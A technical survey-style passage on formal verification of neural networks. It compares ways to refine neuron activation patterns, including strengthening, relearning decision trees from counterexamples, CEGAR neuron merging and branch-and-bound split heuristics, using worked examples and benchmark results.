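*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing et al., 2025) replaces the on/off statuses with learned thresholds. For each neuron and class, it chooses the threshold t that maximises the share of the class's inputs on which the neuron's value is at least t, plus the share of other inputs on which the value is below t. This sum is the neuron's score for the class, and it equals 2 when the neuron separates the class perfectly. The method keeps the k highest-scoring neurons for each class and uses a decision tree to combine them into rules.

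Selecting neurons this way takes little enough computation to use on a six-layer language model that classifies the emotions in Twitter posts. The rules are also short. On the MAGIC benchmark, the method produced six rules with an average of 3.6 conditions. But the rules matched the network's predictions on only 90.8% of inputs, and Geng and colleagues evaluated them on data instead of proving them. A neuron that separates the classes well in the data may not be necessary for a proof.

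In their circuit experiments, Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy removal twice, once testing each step on sampled inputs and once with the verifier α,β-CROWN. On MNIST, the sampled version kept 12.6 neurons on average and took 0.3 seconds per circuit, while the verified version kept 15.8 and took about ten minutes. Only 19.2% of the circuits from the sampled version matched the full network throughout the small region around the inputs, compared with all of those from the verified version. We could likewise remove too much from a pattern if we drop neuron constraints because no known counterexample needs them.

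Hadad and colleagues also use hitting sets to estimate how far a greedy result is from the smallest possible one. They search for groups of up to three components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest hitting set for these groups is therefore a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, the greedy circuit was exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked.

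For patterns, disagreement sets correspond to these groups, and Coarsen produces them as a by-product. Whenever the verifier refutes an attempt to drop a constraint, it returns a counterexample, which we can compare with the starting pattern to get a disagreement set. The size of the smallest hitting set for all these disagreement sets is a lower bound on the size of a provable pattern, and finding it requires no further verifier calls. Geng and colleagues don't report this bound, so we don't know whether 31 constraints is close to the minimum for label 0.

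Verifiers could also speed up the removal of constraints. *PICID* (2025) analyses Marabou's proof after each part of the search that ends without a violation, and extracts a core set of constraints that is enough to prove the result. It uses these cores to speed up the search. If we applied the same analysis to the finished proof of a pattern, we could drop every constraint outside the core in one step. The core may still contain unnecessary constraints, but Coarsen would have fewer to test.

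The verifier's other findings are easier to reuse when we add constraints than when we remove them. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* passes stored combinations of neuron statuses to a SAT solver, a program for logical formulas, which uses them to skip cases or fix the status of more neurons. But Coarsen broadens the query, so a combination that led to no violation under the old constraints may lead to one after we drop a constraint.

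The direct approach would already be practical for the ACAS Xu pattern. Testing its 48 constraints one at a time would take about four hours if each check took as long as the original five-minute proof. Checks with fewer constraints may take longer, but each constraint we drop would make the pattern easier to use as a lemma.

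## Refining the verifier's approximation instead of the property

When we strengthen a pattern, we give up the inputs that no longer follow it. A verifier that can't prove a claim directly can instead pick an undecided neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It has to prove both cases, so the claim doesn't change.

One claim about the small network is that it predicts class 1 whenever x1 is between 0.1 and 4.1 and x2 is between −4.1 and −0.1. N11 is on throughout this box, but N12 is on in one half and off in the other. If we added "N12 off" to the claim, the proof would cover only half the box. Splitting on N12 gives two easy proofs that together cover all of it.

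Splitting cannot make a false claim true. For {N11 on}, the claim holds when N12 is off, but it fails overall because the case with N12 on contains (4, 3). The first case still proves the claim for {N11 on, N12 off}. More generally, each case a verifier proves establishes the claim for the original pattern combined with the splits that led to that case. When the overall claim is false, a tool could save these stronger patterns and keep the one with the highest support, though a case reached after twenty splits may cover very little of the data.

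### Merging neurons

In Elboher and colleagues' version of CEGAR for neural networks, merging neurons must never lower the output. They assume that the network has a single output and that the claim to be verified is that this output never exceeds some threshold, since a few extra neurons can convert other claims to this form.

To find out which neurons can be merged, they classify each hidden neuron in two ways:

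- by its outgoing weights, which must be all positive or all negative
- by its effect on the output, which must always rise or always fall when the neuron's value increases

Most neurons fit none of the four categories, so the method first replaces each neuron with up to four copies. Each copy has all of the original's incoming weights but only the outgoing weights that belong to one category. This leaves the network's output unchanged.

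Two neurons can then merge if they are in the same layer and category. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the original ones. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two originals if the neuron raises the output, and the smaller if it lowers the output. Values from a previous ReLU layer are never negative, so these choices never lower the output. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

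*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* gives a simple example. The input x is between 20 and 21, two hidden neurons have the values 10x and x, and the output is 3·10x + 4·x = 34x. Merging the neurons changes the output to 7·10x = 70x. Suppose the claim is that the output never exceeds 800. The original network satisfies this, with a maximum output of 714, but the merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20. This counterexample is spurious because the original network outputs 680 there, so the method has to separate the two neurons again.

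If a merged neuron stands for many original ones, the spurious counterexample determines which to split off. For each original neuron and each of its incoming connections, Elboher and colleagues calculate:

|original weight − merged weight| × |original value − merged value|

The values are those at the counterexample, and the neuron with the largest product is split off. In their example, three neurons with two inputs each have been merged into one with incoming weights 4 and −1. The spurious counterexample is (1, 0), where the merged neuron has the value 4:

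| Neuron | Incoming weights | Value at (1, 0) | Largest weight difference | Value difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1, −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| v2 | 4, −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v3 | 2, −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The method therefore splits off v1. This lowers the output at (1, 0) by three times v1's outgoing weight, but the rule does not use outgoing weights. A neuron with a large product may have little effect on the output, so removing the counterexample can take several splits.

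The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does. Each refinement undoes some of the merging and no new merging takes place, so the method eventually gets back to the version of the original network with the copies. For ACAS Xu, that version has up to 1,200 hidden neurons instead of 300. In the worst case, the last query may be harder than checking the original network directly.

The ACAS Xu results were mixed. On 90 problems with a limit of 20 hours each, Marabou solved 35 directly and 58 with merging. On the problems solved both ways, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes. On 900 queries about small changes to an input, however, merging reduced the number solved from 893 to 805, even though it was much faster on the queries solved both ways. Current verifiers are so much faster that these results are mainly of historical interest.

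### Later forms of structural CEGAR

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, classify neurons only by their effect on the output, so they need at most two copies of each neuron. In the small network, proving that class 1 wins means showing that N22 − N21 stays below zero. A higher N11 can only lower this difference, and a higher N12 can only raise it. Each of these neurons has one positive and one negative outgoing weight, so the older method would copy both and end up with six hidden neurons, none of which it could merge. The newer method would need no copies, though it couldn't merge any neurons either.

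Liu and colleagues also introduced a way to remove a neuron without merging it, by replacing it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron raises the output and its lower bound if it lowers the output. In one of their examples, the original network's output is 5. Merging two neurons raises it to 15, while replacing one of them with its upper bound raises it only to 7.

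To refine the network, the method either splits a merged neuron or restores a frozen one, depending on which choice scores higher at the counterexample. For a merged neuron, the published score is the sum of the original neurons' values minus the merged neuron's value. This is a strange measure of error, because it can be large even when merging has changed nothing at that point. For example, if two neurons and their merged neuron all have the value 4, the score is 8 − 4 = 4.

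The method still worked much better than its predecessor. On 900 ACAS Xu queries with the largest input changes tested and a one-hour limit, it solved 886, while two versions of the older method solved 327 and 233. On an MNIST network, it solved 20 of the 25 hardest queries, compared with seven for Marabou alone. For the smallest input changes, the method and Marabou alone both solved all 25, but the abstraction increased the average time from 60 to 100 seconds.

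*Tighter Abstract Queries* keeps the older merging method and adjusts the threshold. In its example, the merged network's output is always at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686 to the output. The original therefore never exceeds 800 if the merged network never exceeds 1,486. The merged network's maximum is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

But the upper bound of 714 already proves the claim, and in general raising the threshold never proves anything that the upper bound doesn't. Let U be the upper bound on the original output, L the lower bound on the merged output and c the threshold. The method raises the threshold to c + L − U whenever L exceeds U. Since the merged output is at least L, it can only stay within the new threshold if L ≤ c + L − U, which means U ≤ c. The tool finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the older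 method, and much of this gain probably comes from calculating bounds on the original network.

Convolutional networks allow a different simplification because each neuron depends on only a small part of the previous layer. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) remove some neurons' incoming connections, let those neurons take any value within their bounds, and delete everything that no longer affects the output. If the result is too coarse, they restore some of the connections. This reduced Marabou's running time by 15.7% on average.

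### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers leave the network's structure alone and approximate the ReLUs instead. Suppose the sum z entering a neuron is known to be between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The neuron's status is then undecided, but its output lies between two straight lines:

- upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u)
- lower line: αz, where the verifier can choose any slope α from 0 to 1

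This is called a linear relaxation. It lets the verifier calculate a linear bound on the network's output, and the minimum of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to find.

In the box from the start of this section, the sum entering N12 ranges from −4 to 4, so N12 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 2. We already know that class 1 wins whenever N21 is on, so we only need to show that the sum entering N21 is positive. The relaxation gives:

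0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.2·N12 ≥ 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.4

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.1, −0.1), where it equals −0.3, so the proof fails. In the real network, N12 is 0 at this point and the sum is 0.1, so class 1 wins and the counterexample is spurious. The verifier now splits on N12:

- If N12 is off, the sum is 0.5(x1 − x2), which is at least 0.1.
- If N12 is on, the sum is 0.3x1 − 0.7x2, which is also at least 0.1.

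The verifier has proved both cases, so the claim holds in the whole box. This procedure is called branch and bound because the verifier branches into cases and calculates bounds for each. When a case remains unproved, the verifier splits it on another neuron, which produces a tree of cases. Each case also includes its split constraints, here x1 + x2 ≤ 0 or x1 + x2 ≥ 0, although the bounds above didn't need them.

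### Choosing the next neuron

If the verifier splits on a neuron that is irrelevant to the proof, it has to do the same remaining work in both cases. Ten such splits in a row can multiply the work by 2^10, or about a thousand. *Learning to Split* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to choose neurons, illustrates the importance of this choice with a toy network. Splitting on one neuron rules out a violation in one of the cases, whereas splitting on another only determines which of two inputs is larger, so the search has to continue in both cases.

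These are the usual rules for choosing:

- BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound on the output, using a cheap calculation, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate.
- FSB makes a shortlist using BaBSR's estimates, then tries out the split on each of these neurons and compares the resulting bounds.
- Pseudo-impact, a rule specific to Marabou, estimates how much each split would affect the total amount by which the solver's current solution violates the ReLU constraints.

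For networks with few inputs, a verifier can divide the input ranges instead. The simplest rule is to halve the widest range, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that this ignores how the network depends on each input.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind FSB. For each neuron on the shortlist, the method tries two successive splits instead of one, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice does the most harm. In Marabou, it counts how many other neurons each case settles, a and b, and scores the split as ab/(a + b + 1). A split that settles five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8. Favoring balanced splits makes sense because the verifier has to prove both cases.

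### Using the point where the proof fails

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, argue that these rules neglect useful information. A failed proof identifies a point where the relaxed network violates the claim, and the errors at that point show which neurons made the violation possible. Their method, DRG-BaB, repeats these steps for each case:

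1. Calculate a linear lower bound on the margin, which must stay positive for the claim to hold.
2. If its minimum is positive, the case is proved. Otherwise, find the point x* where the bound is lowest.
3. Run the real network on x*. If it violates the claim, stop, because the counterexample is genuine.
4. If x* is spurious, score the undecided neurons by their error at x*, split on the one with the highest score and add both new cases to the list.

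Finding x* is simple because the bound is linear. x* lies at the lower end of the range for each input with a positive coefficient and at the upper end for each input with a negative coefficient. In our example, the bound is 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.4, so x* is (0.1, −0.1). A linear programming solver could find a more precise point but would slow down a verifier that runs on a GPU. An adversarial attack might find no violation, which would leave the method with no point to analyse.

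The formula uses only the input box, so x* may violate the split constraints of the case it came from. For a claim about a pattern, x* may also violate the pattern, so the third step would have to check that too.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that have equal weights. For the first, the sum z ranges from −2 to 18, so the upper line is 0.9z + 1.8. At x* the sum is 8, and the line gives 9 while the true output is 8, an error of 1. For the second, z ranges from −4 to 4, so the upper line is 0.5z + 2. At x* the sum is 0, and the line gives 2 while the true output is 0, an error of 2. DRG-BaB therefore splits on the second neuron, although its range is much narrower.

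This example shows why width is a bad criterion, but a rule that compared the largest possible errors would also choose the second neuron, without using the counterexample. The error is always largest at z = 0, where it is 1.8 for the first neuron and 2.0 for the second. The counterexample changes the decision if, say, the second neuron's sum is 3 at x*. Its error is then only 0.5, so the first neuron should be split.

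The full score also depends on how the neuron affects the margin. Let A be the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound:

- If A is negative, the score is |A| × (upper line at x* − true output at x*).
- If A is zero or positive, the score is 0.

When a neuron has a positive coefficient, the verifier uses its lower line and can reduce the resulting error by adjusting the slope α. The bounds l and u fix the upper line, so only a split or tighter bounds can improve it. Both weights in the paper's two-neuron example are +1, which would make both scores zero, so the example fits the final rule only if the weights are negative.

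In our box, N12 has a coefficient of −0.2 and an error of 2.0, so its score is 0.4. This equals the difference between the true sum of 0.1 at x* and the relaxed value of −0.3.

### Results for DRG-BaB

Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and tested it on three networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and one for MNIST. Their main baseline was BaBSR, with FSB as a more expensive reference. Each cell gives the mean, followed by the median in brackets:

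| Network | Rule | Branches | Time in seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 (1) | 9.80 (8.12) | 0% |
| | DRG | 8 (0) | 7.07 (7.04) | 0% |
| | FSB | 6 (0) | 10.27 (10.29) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 (5) | 25.18 (4.39) | 3% |
| | DRG | 52,884 (4) | 30.90 (3.04) | 4% |
| | FSB | 19,768 (3) | 19.61 (3.43) | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | BaBSR | 63,474 (52) | 40.66 (3.93) | 5% |
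| | DRG | 48,757 (50) | 29.37 (3.61) | 4% |
| | FSB | 34,936 (32) | 26.11 (4.37) | 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | BaBSR | 911 (0) | 8.53 (0.62) | 1% |
| | DRG | 996 (0) | 9.64 (0.62) | 1% |
| | FSB | 651 (0) | 8.40 (0.72) | 1% |

DRG is a good rule for typical problems. Its median time is the lowest on all three CIFAR-10 networks and ties with BaBSR's on MNIST. Its advantage is less clear on hard problems. DRG's mean time is lower than BaBSR's on two networks and higher on the other two, while FSB has the lowest mean time on every network except CIFAR-10 Deep. The timeout rates and the paper's other counts suggest 100 problems per network. If so, DRG and BaBSR each solved 391 of the 400 problems and FSB solved 394.

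The tests of individual components are more informative about the counterexample's effect. When Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the input region instead of at x*, the mean number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on CIFAR-10 Deep and from 52,884 to 79,847 on CIFAR-10 Wide. The medians stayed the same, so the counterexample seems to help mainly on a few hard problems. Replacing the relaxation's coefficients with gradients from the real network raised the mean on CIFAR-10 Deep far more, to over 300,000 branches.

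Ignoring errors in the lower lines also helped a lot. Compared with a version that counted both kinds of error, the final rule needed fewer branches on 124 problems, the same number on 167 and more on one. The paper's own totals are 63, 133 and zero because they leave out CIFAR-10 Base, the network where the final rule needed more branches on one problem.

### When a better choice is worth the cost

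A rule that takes longer per branch still saves time overall if it reduces the number of branches by a larger factor. We can estimate both factors from the means for CIFAR-10 Wide and Base, where the trees are large enough for start-up time to matter little. FSB took about 32% and 17% longer per branch than BaBSR but needed 41% and 45% fewer branches, so it was clearly faster overall. DRG took no longer per branch than BaBSR, but it needed more branches on CIFAR-10 Wide.

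DRG may offer no gain on easy problems. At least half of the MNIST problems needed no branching, and DRG was at least as fast as BaBSR on only 44% of them.

In an extreme contrast reported by Davis and colleagues, lookahead increased Marabou's time on one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but reduced it on a hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds. With lookahead, choosing neurons took 87.5% of the time on the easy problem and only about a tenth on the hard one. A sensible policy would be to start with a quick rule for choosing neurons and switch to a slower one if the problem isn't solved within a few seconds.

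One of their benchmarks consists of 235 claims about activation patterns, like those a rule extractor produces. With a limit of 30 minutes per claim, adding lookahead raised the number of claims Marabou solved from 30 to 47 with BaBSR and from 19 to 24 with pseudo-impact. The gain over BaBSR depends on the settings, since other versions of lookahead solved as few as 36. Even the best version left 80% of the claims undecided, and it solved the rest in less than four seconds on average. A moderately longer time limit probably wouldn't help with most of the undecided claims, so it may make more sense to change the pattern or try another verifier.

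Lookahead made less difference in α,β-CROWN, which already uses FSB. It cut the average time by 15% to 24% on problems that needed branching, but the verifier solved only two more of them.

### How leading verifiers choose in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. According to *Closing the Loop*, published in September 2026, its default rule is k-FSB, a version of FSB with a small shortlist. The leading verifier therefore chooses neurons by trying out splits, and doesn't rank them by their errors at a spurious counterexample. It also reduces the need for splitting by adding further linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and it gives some smaller networks to a general optimisation solver.

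In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the teams behind the next three tools describe different approaches. Vibecheck, which came second, splits on neurons using a GPU and combines several kinds of bounds. PyRAT, in third place, divides the input ranges for small problems and splits on neurons in larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT, in fourth, reuses ruled-out combinations of neuron statuses within a single search.

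None of the 13 descriptions mentions merging neurons into a smaller network. One entry, SuperSimple, does not use splitting. It searches for a counterexample, tries to prove the claim with a linear relaxation, and stops if neither works. It still finished ninth, ahead of several tools that split.

Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with BaBSR, FSB and pseudo-impact, but not with DRG. A verifier could combine the two approaches by shortlisting splits with DRG scores and then trying them out. FSB already does this with BaBSR's estimates, which take about as much computation as DRG's scores.

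## Re-running the rule learner on counterexamples

Strengthening changes one failed pattern but not the decision tree that produced it. In the 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues also mention the alternative of adding the counterexample to the data as an input that violates the postcondition, retraining the tree, and checking the new patterns. The network stays the same.

Gopinath and colleagues object that relearning may take too many verifier calls if it needs many rounds of refinement. The worry is reasonable, because strengthening needs at most three checks per pattern and relearning has no such limit. But their ACAS Xu proof used strengthening, and they give no count of verifier calls for relearning on any network. They also don't describe relearning as a feature of Prophecy, though a user could append counterexamples to the training file and run the tool's "analyze" command again.

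Labelling a counterexample takes one run of the network if the postcondition concerns the prediction, but a person has to supply the label if the postcondition concerns correct classification.

### Relearning from {N11 on}

In the small network, the first tree proposed {N11 on}, and the verifier refuted it with (4, 3). Adding that input gives five inputs, three of which satisfy the postcondition. The Gini impurity of the whole set is 2 · 3/5 · 2/5 = 0.48. The verifier's next counterexample will be (−1, 0), which brings the impurity to 0.5. This is how the two possible splits compare in each round:

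| Data | Split on | Inputs with the neuron on | Inputs with the neuron off | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with (4, 3) | N11 | 3 yes, 1 no | 1 no | 4/5 · 0.375 = 0.300 |
| | N12 | 1 yes, 2 no | 2 yes | 3/5 · 0.444 = 0.267 |
| with (4, 3) and (−1, 0) | N11 | 3 yes, 1 no | 2 no | 4/6 · 0.375 = 0.250 |
| | N12 | 1 yes, 2 no | 2 yes, 1 no | 3/6 · 0.444 + 3/6 · 0.444 = 0.444 |

With (4, 3) in the data, the tree splits on N12 first. The two inputs with N12 off both satisfy the postcondition, so the tree stops there and yields the candidate rule {N12 off}. The verifier refutes this rule with the counterexample (−1, 0), where all neurons are off and the scores tie.

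With both counterexamples in the data, N11 is the better first split. The branch with N11 on still contains (4, 3), so the tree splits it on N12. This gives {N11 on, N12 off}, which the verifier proves on the third check.

The verifier's choice of counterexamples doesn't affect the trees here. The combination of N11 on and N12 off is safe, so every violation of {N11 on} has both first-layer neurons on, and every violation of {N12 off} has both off. The learner uses only these statuses, so (2, 1) would have led to the same trees as (4, 3).

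Strengthening can reach this pattern on the second check if we skip the check in the unanimity step, which would repeat the first one. But it discards the pattern if it starts from the signature of (1, 0). Relearning takes one more check but can't discard the pattern that way. Once (4, 3) is in the data, {N11 on, N12 on} is impure, and the filter removes it before it reaches the verifier.

### How the split rule changes the result

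The 2019 paper illustrates tree learning with the same five inputs, including (4, 3), but its tree yields {N11 on, N12 off} immediately. A tree that minimises Gini impurity would yield {N12 off}, as shown above, and so would one that maximises information gain (the reduction in entropy), which is 0.420 bits for N12 and 0.322 bits for N11.

Gain ratio, another common rule, divides the information gain by the entropy of the group sizes. It gives N11 the higher score, 0.446 to 0.433, and would produce the tree in the paper. Relearning would then reach a proof on the second check instead of the third. Prophecy uses decision trees from the scikit-learn library, which use Gini impurity by default.

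### Why relearning ends for on/off patterns

By definition, no recorded counterexample follows a pure pattern. For a pure pattern in a single layer, any counterexample the verifier finds must also have a layer signature that no earlier violating input has. If an earlier violating input had the same signature, it would follow the pattern too, and the pattern wouldn't be pure.

A layer of n neurons has 2^n signatures, so relearning can produce at most 2^n counterexamples, or four in the small network. One of the four signatures already belongs to a violating input in the original data, (0, 1), and another is safe. The run above used the other two.

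If the learner keeps splitting until no further split is possible, and the verifier checks every pure pattern and always reaches an answer, the proved patterns also cover every input in the data that any true pattern in that layer could cover. When a true pattern covers an input, no violation anywhere shares that input's signature, so further splits can always separate it from the violating inputs, and it ends up in a pure leaf. Strengthening does not guarantee this coverage.

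The limit of 2^n counterexamples is of little practical use. For the 50 neurons in layer 5 of the ACAS Xu network, it is about 10^15, which would take about 11 billion years at five minutes per check.

Small examples can come close to the limit. Take a network whose three outputs are A = ReLU(x1), B = ReLU(x2) and C = ReLU(x3), with the postcondition that all three are positive. The data contain (1, 1, 1), which satisfies it, and (−1, −1, −1), which doesn't. Suppose the tree minimises Gini impurity and breaks ties alphabetically. The number of checks then depends on the verifier's counterexamples:

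- If each counterexample has only the constrained neurons on, relearning tries {A on}, {B on}, {C on} and then all three pairs before it reaches {A on, B on, C on}. That makes seven checks.
- If each counterexample has only one neuron off, the tree can get there in four checks, through {A on}, {C on} and {B on, C on}.

A counterexample that differs from the supporting inputs on just one neuron identifies the missing constraint, while one that differs on many neurons leaves several candidates. Strengthening needs only two checks here because B and C are both on for the single supporting input of {A on}, so the unanimity step adds them together.

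### Numerical thresholds can prevent termination

The argument about signatures doesn't apply to the numerical thresholds that Prophecy also accepts, because there are infinitely many possible thresholds. Relearning can continue forever even on the small network.

In the original data, class 1 fails to win on only one input. N11 is 0 on that input and at least 1 on the others. A learner that places thresholds midway between neighbouring values, as scikit-learn does, therefore produces the rule "if N11 is at most 0.5, class 1 does not win". This rule is false, because at (0.25, −0.25) N11 is 0.5 and class 1 wins. Adding this input to the data lowers the threshold to 0.25, but (0.125, −0.125) is a counterexample to the new rule.

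Every counterexample has a positive value of N11, so the next threshold is also positive and at most half the previous one. The tree can't avoid this by splitting on N12, because N12 is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have different labels. The process would never end in exact arithmetic, but in practice it stops when the numbers become too small for the verifier to distinguish. The on/off learner finds the right rule, {N11 off}, on its first attempt.

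### One counterexample in a large data set

Adding one input to a set of five can change the splits near the root of the tree, but adding one to the 384,221 inputs for ACAS Xu rarely will. The learner will probably produce the same leaf as before, but that leaf will now contain one violating input and need another split.

The learner splits the leaf on the neuron for which the fewest supporting inputs have the same status as the counterexample. If k supporting inputs share the counterexample's status on a neuron, splitting on that neuron groups them with the counterexample and leaves the other group pure. The weighted Gini impurity is then proportional to k/(k + 1), which is lowest for the smallest k.

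If k is zero, the neuron is unanimous and belongs to the counterexample's disagreement set. The pattern then gains one constraint and keeps all its supporting inputs, whereas the unanimity step would have constrained every unanimous neuron. If the smallest k is 500, the large ACAS Xu pattern loses 500 of its 109,417 inputs, though further splits may recover some of them in other patterns. On large data sets, relearning therefore resembles a guided form of strengthening that usually constrains one more neuron at a time.

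Re-running the learner on counterexamples only works if it fits the data exactly. Many tree learners prune small branches or require a minimum number of inputs per leaf to avoid fitting noise. Such a learner might fail to split off one violating input among 109,417. The leaf would then stay impure, and the purity filter would discard a pattern that covers more than a quarter of the data.

### The same loop for program invariants

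Relearning from counterexamples has a longer record in the verification of ordinary programs. A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true every time the loop begins another pass. To be useful, it must also imply the result that the programmer wants to guarantee. In *ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014), a learner proposes invariants and a program verifier, called the teacher, checks them. The learner receives three kinds of data:

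- examples, which are program states that the invariant must include
- counterexamples, which are states that it must exclude
- implications, which are pairs of states (x, y) such that the invariant must include y if it includes x

Implications are necessary because a proposed invariant can fail without showing which state it misclassifies. In one of the paper's programs, the learner proposes "if i > 50, then j = 1". The invariant holds when i = 50 and j = 0, but one pass through the loop leads to i = 51 and j = 0, where it fails. The teacher can't determine whether the right invariant excludes the earlier state or includes the later one. Older methods picked one arbitrarily, which could rule out the right invariant.

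Garg and colleagues say that a learner strongly converges if it finds a correct invariant after finitely many rounds, whatever valid data the teacher returns. They prove that if there are only finitely many possible hypotheses, every learner that always fits its data strongly converges. This holds because each response from the teacher contradicts the current hypothesis, so the learner can never propose it again.

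For invariants with numerical constants, they search among formulas whose constants lie between −M and M, and raise M only when no formula fits. A similar restriction would stop the endless halving of thresholds in the small network. For example, if thresholds had to be multiples of 0.5, the learner would move from 0.5 to 0 after one counterexample and reach the rule "N11 is at most 0", which is true.

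A learner that is guaranteed to converge may still need many rounds. The same paper proves that, for a class of invariants about arrays and lists, no learner of this kind can always finish in polynomial time when the number of variables is unbounded. The paper's own learner for that class takes polynomial time per round, but the number of rounds may not be polynomial.

### How many rounds decision trees needed

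In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues adapted a standard tree learner to accept implications. They switched off pruning so that each tree would fit all the data. They also tried different ways to choose splits, including one that penalises splits that separate the two states of an implication.

With this penalty, the learner found an invariant for all 55 programs in their table. It took a median of nine rounds and a mean of 22, but three programs took more than 100, up to a maximum of 120. The authors were surprised that it always succeeded, since this version had no proof of convergence. The version published in 2016 adds a tree learner that is proven to converge.

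They also added three irrelevant variables to some programs. One program still took two rounds, but another went from 11 rounds to 68. That could be a problem for networks, where a layer may contain dozens of neurons that have little to do with the postcondition.

For each of the 55 programs, all the rounds together took at most 8.3 seconds. At five minutes per check, as for the ACAS Xu pattern, nine rounds would take 45 minutes and 120 would take ten hours. Retraining the tree would add less than a minute per round, based on the 2019 average of 45 seconds per layer, so verification would take most of the time.

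The teacher also looked for counterexamples with small values first, because invariants rarely involve large constants. The three-neuron example suggests a similar policy for networks, which is to ask the verifier for counterexamples that differ from a supporting input on as few neurons as possible.

### What carries over to neuron patterns

A claim about a feed-forward network involves no loop, so relearning doesn't need implications. Running the network on an input shows whether the output satisfies the postcondition. Every genuine counterexample to a pattern is an input whose output violates the postcondition, so an ordinary tree learner is enough.

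The convergence result also applies here, but it gives a weaker limit than the argument from signatures. A tree over n neurons can represent any of the 2^(2^n) ways to divide the signatures into "yes" and "no". For four neurons, ruling out one way at a time would give a limit of 65,536, compared with 16 from the signature argument.

An invariant must include every state that the program can reach, so its learner can't leave out an inconvenient example, whereas a pattern can leave out inputs, which makes it easier to find one that is provable. The pattern learner needs this freedom because on/off statuses carry less information than program variables. The tree learner for programs can always separate two different states by the value of some variable, but (1, 0) and (4, 3) have the same first-layer statuses, so relearning has to leave out (1, 0).

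### Strengthening or relearning

The table compares relearning with the 2019 strengthening sequence, assuming on/off patterns in one layer and a tree that fits the data as closely as the statuses allow:

| | Strengthening | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier calls | at most three per pattern | no useful limit |
| Supporting inputs kept | all of them, or only those with the same layer signature as one input | in the end, all that any true pattern in the layer covers, possibly spread over several patterns |
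| Use of the counterexample | triggers the next step | also influences which neurons the tree selects |
| Effect on other rules | none | may change or remove them |
| After a timeout | can try a stronger pattern | has no new input to learn from |
| Possible endings | a proof or a discarded pattern | proved patterns or no pure pattern left, if the verifier always answers |

Adding a counterexample can also change other rules, as it did in the small network. The first tree contained the rule that class 1 doesn't win when N11 is off, which is true everywhere. After we added (4, 3), the tree replaced it with a narrower rule that also required N12 to be on. The original rule came back in the next round, but losing it would have caused trouble for anyone who had already built a monitor or a larger proof on it. Saving every proved pattern avoids this problem, since a proof stays valid as long as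 the network doesn't change.

Relearning can also distort measured support. When the learner produces the rule {N11 off} again, two inputs support it instead of one, but the second is (−1, 0), a counterexample from the verifier. Counterexamples may be nothing like the inputs the network receives in use, so we should leave them out when counting support.

A compromise is to relearn only inside the failed leaf and leave the other rules unchanged. We keep the failed pattern, use one more neuron to split its supporting inputs from the counterexample, and check the pattern that still covers a chosen supporting input. In the small network, choosing (0, −1) or (1, −1) adds "N12 off" to {N11 on}, and the second check gives a proof whichever split rule we use.

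This version also needs far fewer checks in the worst case. Each failed check adds at least one neuron to the pattern, so a pattern that starts with one constraint needs at most n checks before the verifier proves it or no neuron can separate the chosen input from a counterexample. For a layer of 50 neurons, that is at most about four hours at five minutes per check. However, an unhelpful early split stays in the pattern at least until there is a proof, when we could try to remove it.

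Each query in this version is narrower than the one before, so the method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* could speed up verification. Full relearning benefits less because it can replace {N11 on} with {N12 off}, which is neither narrower nor broader.

No published experiment appears to compare relearning with strengthening on a neural network, including in work from 2025 and 2026. It wouldn't be hard to apply both methods to the same failed patterns, with the same verifier and time limit, and record the verifier calls and the remaining support.

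*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents a closely related method, RF-ProVe, which trains randomised decision trees to find boxes of inputs for which a network gives a certain output. A leaf may look pure only because it has too little data, so the method tests each box on new samples drawn from it. The result is probabilistic, and the rules describe inputs rather than neurons.

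The same kind of sampling could reduce verifier calls during relearning. In the small network, about 12% of random directions with N11 on violate the postcondition, so 20 samples would find a violation about 92% of the time. For {N12 off}, half of all directions violate it. Sampling would probably refute both false candidates, so the verifier would be needed only for the final proof. It would help less in a large network if violations are rare or few random inputs follow the pattern.

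## Retraining the network on counterexamples

Retraining changes the network's weights until the network meets a requirement set in advance. Strengthening and relearning instead change the rule and leave the network unchanged.

Whether to retrain the network or narrow the rule depends on what the network should do at the counterexample. The rule {N11 on} came from four inputs, and nobody required it. If class 2 is the right answer at (4, 3), the rule was too broad, and retraining would teach the network a mistake. But if a designer had specified that class 1 must win whenever x1 > x2, the same input would show a fault in the network, and narrowing the rule would leave that fault in place. Some counterexamples, such as an image of noise, have no right label and fit neither case.

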